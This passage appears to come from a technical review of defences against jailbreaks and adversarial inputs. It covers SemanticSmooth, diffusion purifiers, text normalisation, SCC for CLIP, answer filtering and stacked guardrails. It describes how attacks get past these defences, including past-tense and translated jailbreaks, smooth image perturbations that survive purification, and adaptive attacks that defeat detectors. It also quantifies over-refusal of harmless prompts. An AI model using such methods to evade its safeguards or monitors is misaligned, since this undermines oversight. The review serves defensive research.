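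Even the results of direct attacks may understate the risk. PromptRS succeeded less often when it attacked SemanticSmooth directly (22.7%) than when it reused old prompts (28.7%). An attacker with access to the defended model could have reused those prompts too, so the direct search must have missed attacks that work. Ji and colleagues also use GPT-3.5 both to judge responses inside the defence and to score the attacks. If GPT-3.5 mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal, the error can affect both the vote and the reported success rate.

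The method isn't entirely independent of known attacks either, because Ji and colleagues trained the selection network on GCG and PAIR prompts. The network still helped against PromptRS, which they had left out of training. PromptRS succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% when the changes were chosen at random.

SemanticSmooth is slow because each prompt needs ten rewrites and ten answers. Moving from one GPU to four made it fifteen times faster, reducing the average time to 3.4 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for the undefended model. Four times the hardware wouldn't normally produce that large a speed-up, so the one-GPU time probably reflects inefficient code as well as the extra work.

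Rewording a prompt is least likely to stop an attack that is itself an ordinary rewording. A paraphrase of a past-tense question is usually still a past-tense question. Two of SemanticSmooth's seven changes, past tense and translation, loosely resemble known jailbreaks. The past-tense change only turns "write" into "wrote", whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion's attack asks how people used to do something. Testing the defence on plain harmful requests would show whether it ever turns a refusal into an answer.

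### Cleaning up images

Image purifiers such as DiffPure try to return an altered picture to an ordinary form. DiffPure adds random noise to the picture, removes it with a diffusion model trained for that purpose, and passes the result to the classifier. If x is the original picture and δ the attacker's change, the noisy picture is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;z$$

where z is random noise and αₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The picture and the attacker's change shrink by the same factor, so noise that hides the change also hides equally faint details of the picture.

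The amount of noise therefore matters. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet at three noise settings. Raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy under attack from 40.6% to 48.2% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 74.0% to 72.9%. Raising it further to 0.4 reduced them to 41.7% and 61.7%, respectively.

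Purification relies on the attack not looking like part of an ordinary picture. Suppose the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel, which easily hides a change of 0.03 in any one pixel. If an attacker brightens all 1,024 pixels of a small picture by 0.03, the average brightness also rises by 0.03. That is about four times the random error the noise adds to the average, which is 0.25/32, or about 0.008. The brightening therefore survives the noise, and the diffusion model is unlikely to remove it because ordinary photographs vary in brightness.

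Broad, smooth changes defeat standard purifiers. *TARO* (2026) tested purifiers on CIFAR-10 against an attack whose changes stay close to the statistics of natural images. Accuracy on the attacked images was 0.0% for both DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and a simpler one-step purifier. TARO, the paper's own purifier, was much more robust.

Even against faint pixel noise, purification may protect a model without removing the adversarial changes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the protection to randomness. In its tests, the purifiers failed to remove adversarial changes once the attacker knew the random numbers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often smooth out the effects of a change. The 2024 paper proposes including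 adversarial changes in the diffusion model's training, which makes the defence depend on the choice of attacks again.

### Why purifiers are hard to test

The original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later experiments found that such gains had been overestimated. This happened partly because an attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes a lot of memory. *ADBM* (2024) explains that DiffPure's developers used an approximate gradient instead, which later researchers identified as a flawed basis for an attack.

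Another common shortcut is to compute the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that this is reasonable for simple blurring or JPEG compression, but wrong for diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even unattacked images. The 2025 frequency-domain paper reports 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that uses this shortcut. That figure is weak evidence of robustness because the attack uses the wrong gradient.

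Better tests take a lot of computation. *NADD* (2026) notes that denoising can take several hundred steps, and it measures accuracy under attack on only 512 images. At that sample size, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about four points. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one unsuccessful attack with a limit of 8/255 left a diffusion purifier at 69% accuracy, although an earlier attack had cut accuracy to 42% with half that limit. The paper's successful attack ran for two days on two A100 GPUs. A developer who can't run such an attack may easily conclude that a purifier works.

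### Cleaning up text

Text normalisation does a similar job for writing, for example by correcting misspellings and replacing lookalike characters with ordinary letters. *Modeling the Attack* (Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) uses it to detect AI-generated text that someone has altered to look human. The detector normalises the text and measures how much that changes it, using edit distance, shared vocabulary and similarity of meaning. It then classifies the original text with these measurements as extra inputs.

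They compared it with an adversarially trained detector and with detectors that need no labelled training data, such as Binoculars, which flags text that is unusually predictable to language models. The table shows the percentage of altered AI texts that each detector caught, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. Each column combines several alterations of one kind.

| Detector | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
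|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 14.2 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 59.3 | 53.3 | 48.8 |
| With normalisation | 91.2 | 88.7 | 82.6 |

Building a detector without reference to any attack doesn't make it robust. Binoculars, which was built this way, caught 85.7% of unaltered AI texts but almost none of those with altered sentences. *T-Detect* (2025) describes another such detector, names character-level changes as its main weakness, and recommends normalising text before detection.

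The normalising detector's lead is large, but the adversarially trained detector's training data included all these kinds of change, so the comparison doesn't test unseen attacks. The false-alarm rate is also imprecise, because the test set held only about 109 human texts and the position of the 1% threshold depends on a single one.

It's also unclear why normalisation should help with paraphrases. A fluent paraphrase is already ordinary text, so cleaning it up should change little. The detector may have learned to treat signs of tampering as signs of AI, because only the AI texts in the adversarial training data had been altered. If the normalising detector learned from the same data, it might wrongly flag human writing that has many spelling mistakes. An attacker could also choose changes that normalisation leaves alone, and Sai Teja and colleagues say their detector still needs testing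 against attackers who learn to do this.

### Checking whether different views agree

An attack tuned to one exact picture may stop working when the picture is flipped or slightly blurred by noise. *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents SCC, a method that uses this weakness to repair pictures before CLIP classifies them.

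1. Make a small change to the picture that moves its embedding away from where the attack may have put it.
2. Classify several views of the result, some flipped and all with a little added noise.
3. Average the predictions and use them to blend the text embeddings of the likely classes into one target, t_soft.
4. Search for a correction δ, of at most 4/255 per pixel value, that moves the picture towards this target and away from the closest competing class.
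5. Classify views of the corrected picture and average the results.

The main part of the search maximises

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,t_{\text{soft}}\big)-\max_{k\neq\hat y}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,t_k\big)$$

where f is the image encoder, the tₖ are the text embeddings of the classes and ŷ is the current best guess. It's much like an ordinary attack with the goal reversed.

The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on 16 datasets. PMG-AFT is an adversarial fine-tuning method whose training limit matches each attack. TTC is an earlier repair method that only pushes the embedding away from its starting point.

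| Defence | No attack | Attack up to 1/255 | Attack up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 | 28.8 | 10.7 |
| TTC | 59.8 | 39.2 | 20.6 |
| SCC | 60.2 | 51.7 | 27.9 |

SCC hardly reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, and in a speed test it took 0.0125 seconds per picture, compared with 0.37 seconds for a method that uses 64 views. Most of the gain over TTC comes from averaging over views, which alone raised accuracy under the weaker attack to 48.0%, compared with 39.8% for the comparison with text embeddings.

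However, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the repair steps, so the figures show how well SCC repairs pictures made to fool plain CLIP. An attack that took the repair into account might do much better. PMG-AFT faced a harder test because adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, which the attacker could examine. Liu and colleagues also increased the number of repair steps from two to five for the stronger attack, but someone running a deployed system wouldn't know which attack to expect.

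Agreement between views helps only if the attack affects them differently. If an attack makes a picture of a dog look like a wolf in every view, the target will be "wolf", and the correction will reinforce the mistake. Agreement also doesn't help against a harmful request written in a picture, because the model reads the request correctly.

### Checking the answer

Of the four approaches, checking the model's answer depends least on how the attack reached the model. A harmful request can take many forms, but an answer useful to the attacker has to contain the harmful information. A check on the answer could therefore catch requests written in the past tense, translated or presented as images, even if nobody had anticipated those forms.

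Checking the answer assumes that the harm is visible in it. But a street address may be harmless or dangerous, depending on who asked for it. An AI agent that deletes a file may be following the user's wishes or an instruction hidden in an email, and the action is the same in both cases. The attacker can also influence what the checker reads, because the answer depends on the prompt. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used to judge answers are themselves vulnerable to adversarial examples.

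Direct evidence is limited. Ji and colleagues describe LLMFilter as a model screening its own responses, but under the instruction they list, the model judges whether the input is harmful, so their results seem to measure how well it screens prompts. With this filter on GPT-3.5, PAIR succeeded 9.3% of the time when the prompts came from attacks on the undefended model, but 43.3% of the time when it attacked the filtered model directly. LLMFilter uses the same model to judge the request and to answer it, so a prompt that misleads the model in one role may well mislead it in the other.

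### False alarms and refusals

Chatbots usually abstain by refusing. LLMFilter wrongly flagged 11% to 12% of harmless prompts with Vicuna and 21% to 25% with Llama-2. An earlier version of the paper (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found a rate of only 2.2% to 3.8% with GPT-3.5, so the rate depends heavily on the model.

Wrongly flagging 2.2% of harmless requests can still be too many when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a filter catches 90% of those. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 900 and wrongly block about 22,000, so about 96% of the blocked requests would be harmless. A company could send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them all, but this adds delay and cost.

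The rule for combining checks also affects how often a defence refuses harmless prompts. Erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of a prompt, asks the model whether each of 20 shortened versions is harmful, and refuses if the answer is yes for any of them. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 20 checks would wrongly flag 18% of harmless prompts. The measured rate on Vicuna was 17.5% to 20.4%. Erase-and-check is the most robust defence in the first table, but it reduced Vicuna's PiQA accuracy from 68.4% to 28.6%. The learning theory of abstention limits rejections of ordinary inputs for the same reason.

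### Attackers who know the defence

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked include protective instructions, training on attacks, separate detectors and hidden test signals. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. One trained defence against prompt injection let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but 96% of attacks adapted to it. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth.

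The researchers used automated searches and a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. Low success rates for a standard list of old jailbreaks, or for one automated attack, are therefore poor evidence that a defence will last.

The study was designed to test whether the defences could be broken, regardless of the resources required. The attackers had plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, feedback on how suspicious each attempt looked. A company can withhold that feedback, limit attempts and suspend accounts, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The 12 defences tested did not include SemanticSmooth or image purifiers.

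Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness against the kinds of attack it searches for during training. Choosing a perturbation set therefore also has an advantage, because it gives training a definite target. Most of the defences in this section have been tested less severely than adversarial training.

### Are several partial defences enough?

Developers often reply that no single defence has to be perfect, because an attack must get past all of them. The chance that three defences all fail is

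$$\Pr(F_1)\times\Pr(F_2\mid F_1)\times\Pr(F_3\mid F_1,F_2)$$

where Fᵢ means that defence i fails. If each lets through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If half of the attacks that pass one defence also pass the next, the figure is 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%. False alarms accumulate as well, as they do in erase-and-check.

Defences that share a model, training examples or an assumption about attacks will tend to fail on the same attacks. Three of the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' study are similar language models fine-tuned on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. Adding one such detector to another may help less than expected from their separate scores. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of guardrails and conclude that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem. They still recommend detectors as a limited part of a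 broader defence, because detectors are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

Rewording, normalisation and agreement between views also share a weakness, which is that they work best on attacks that are fragile or look unusual, such as a string of odd tokens. A fluent request in the past tense is neither fragile nor unusual, so it could pass all three. A check on the answer relies on a different assumption and is probably the most useful addition to any of them. If it is combined with rewording, an attack must survive changes to its wording and also produce an answer that is useful but doesn't look harmful.

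Researchers can't work out how much harder that is in practice by testing each defence separately. They would have to let attackers adapt to the whole combination, then report how often the attacks succeed and how many harmless requests the combination blocks.
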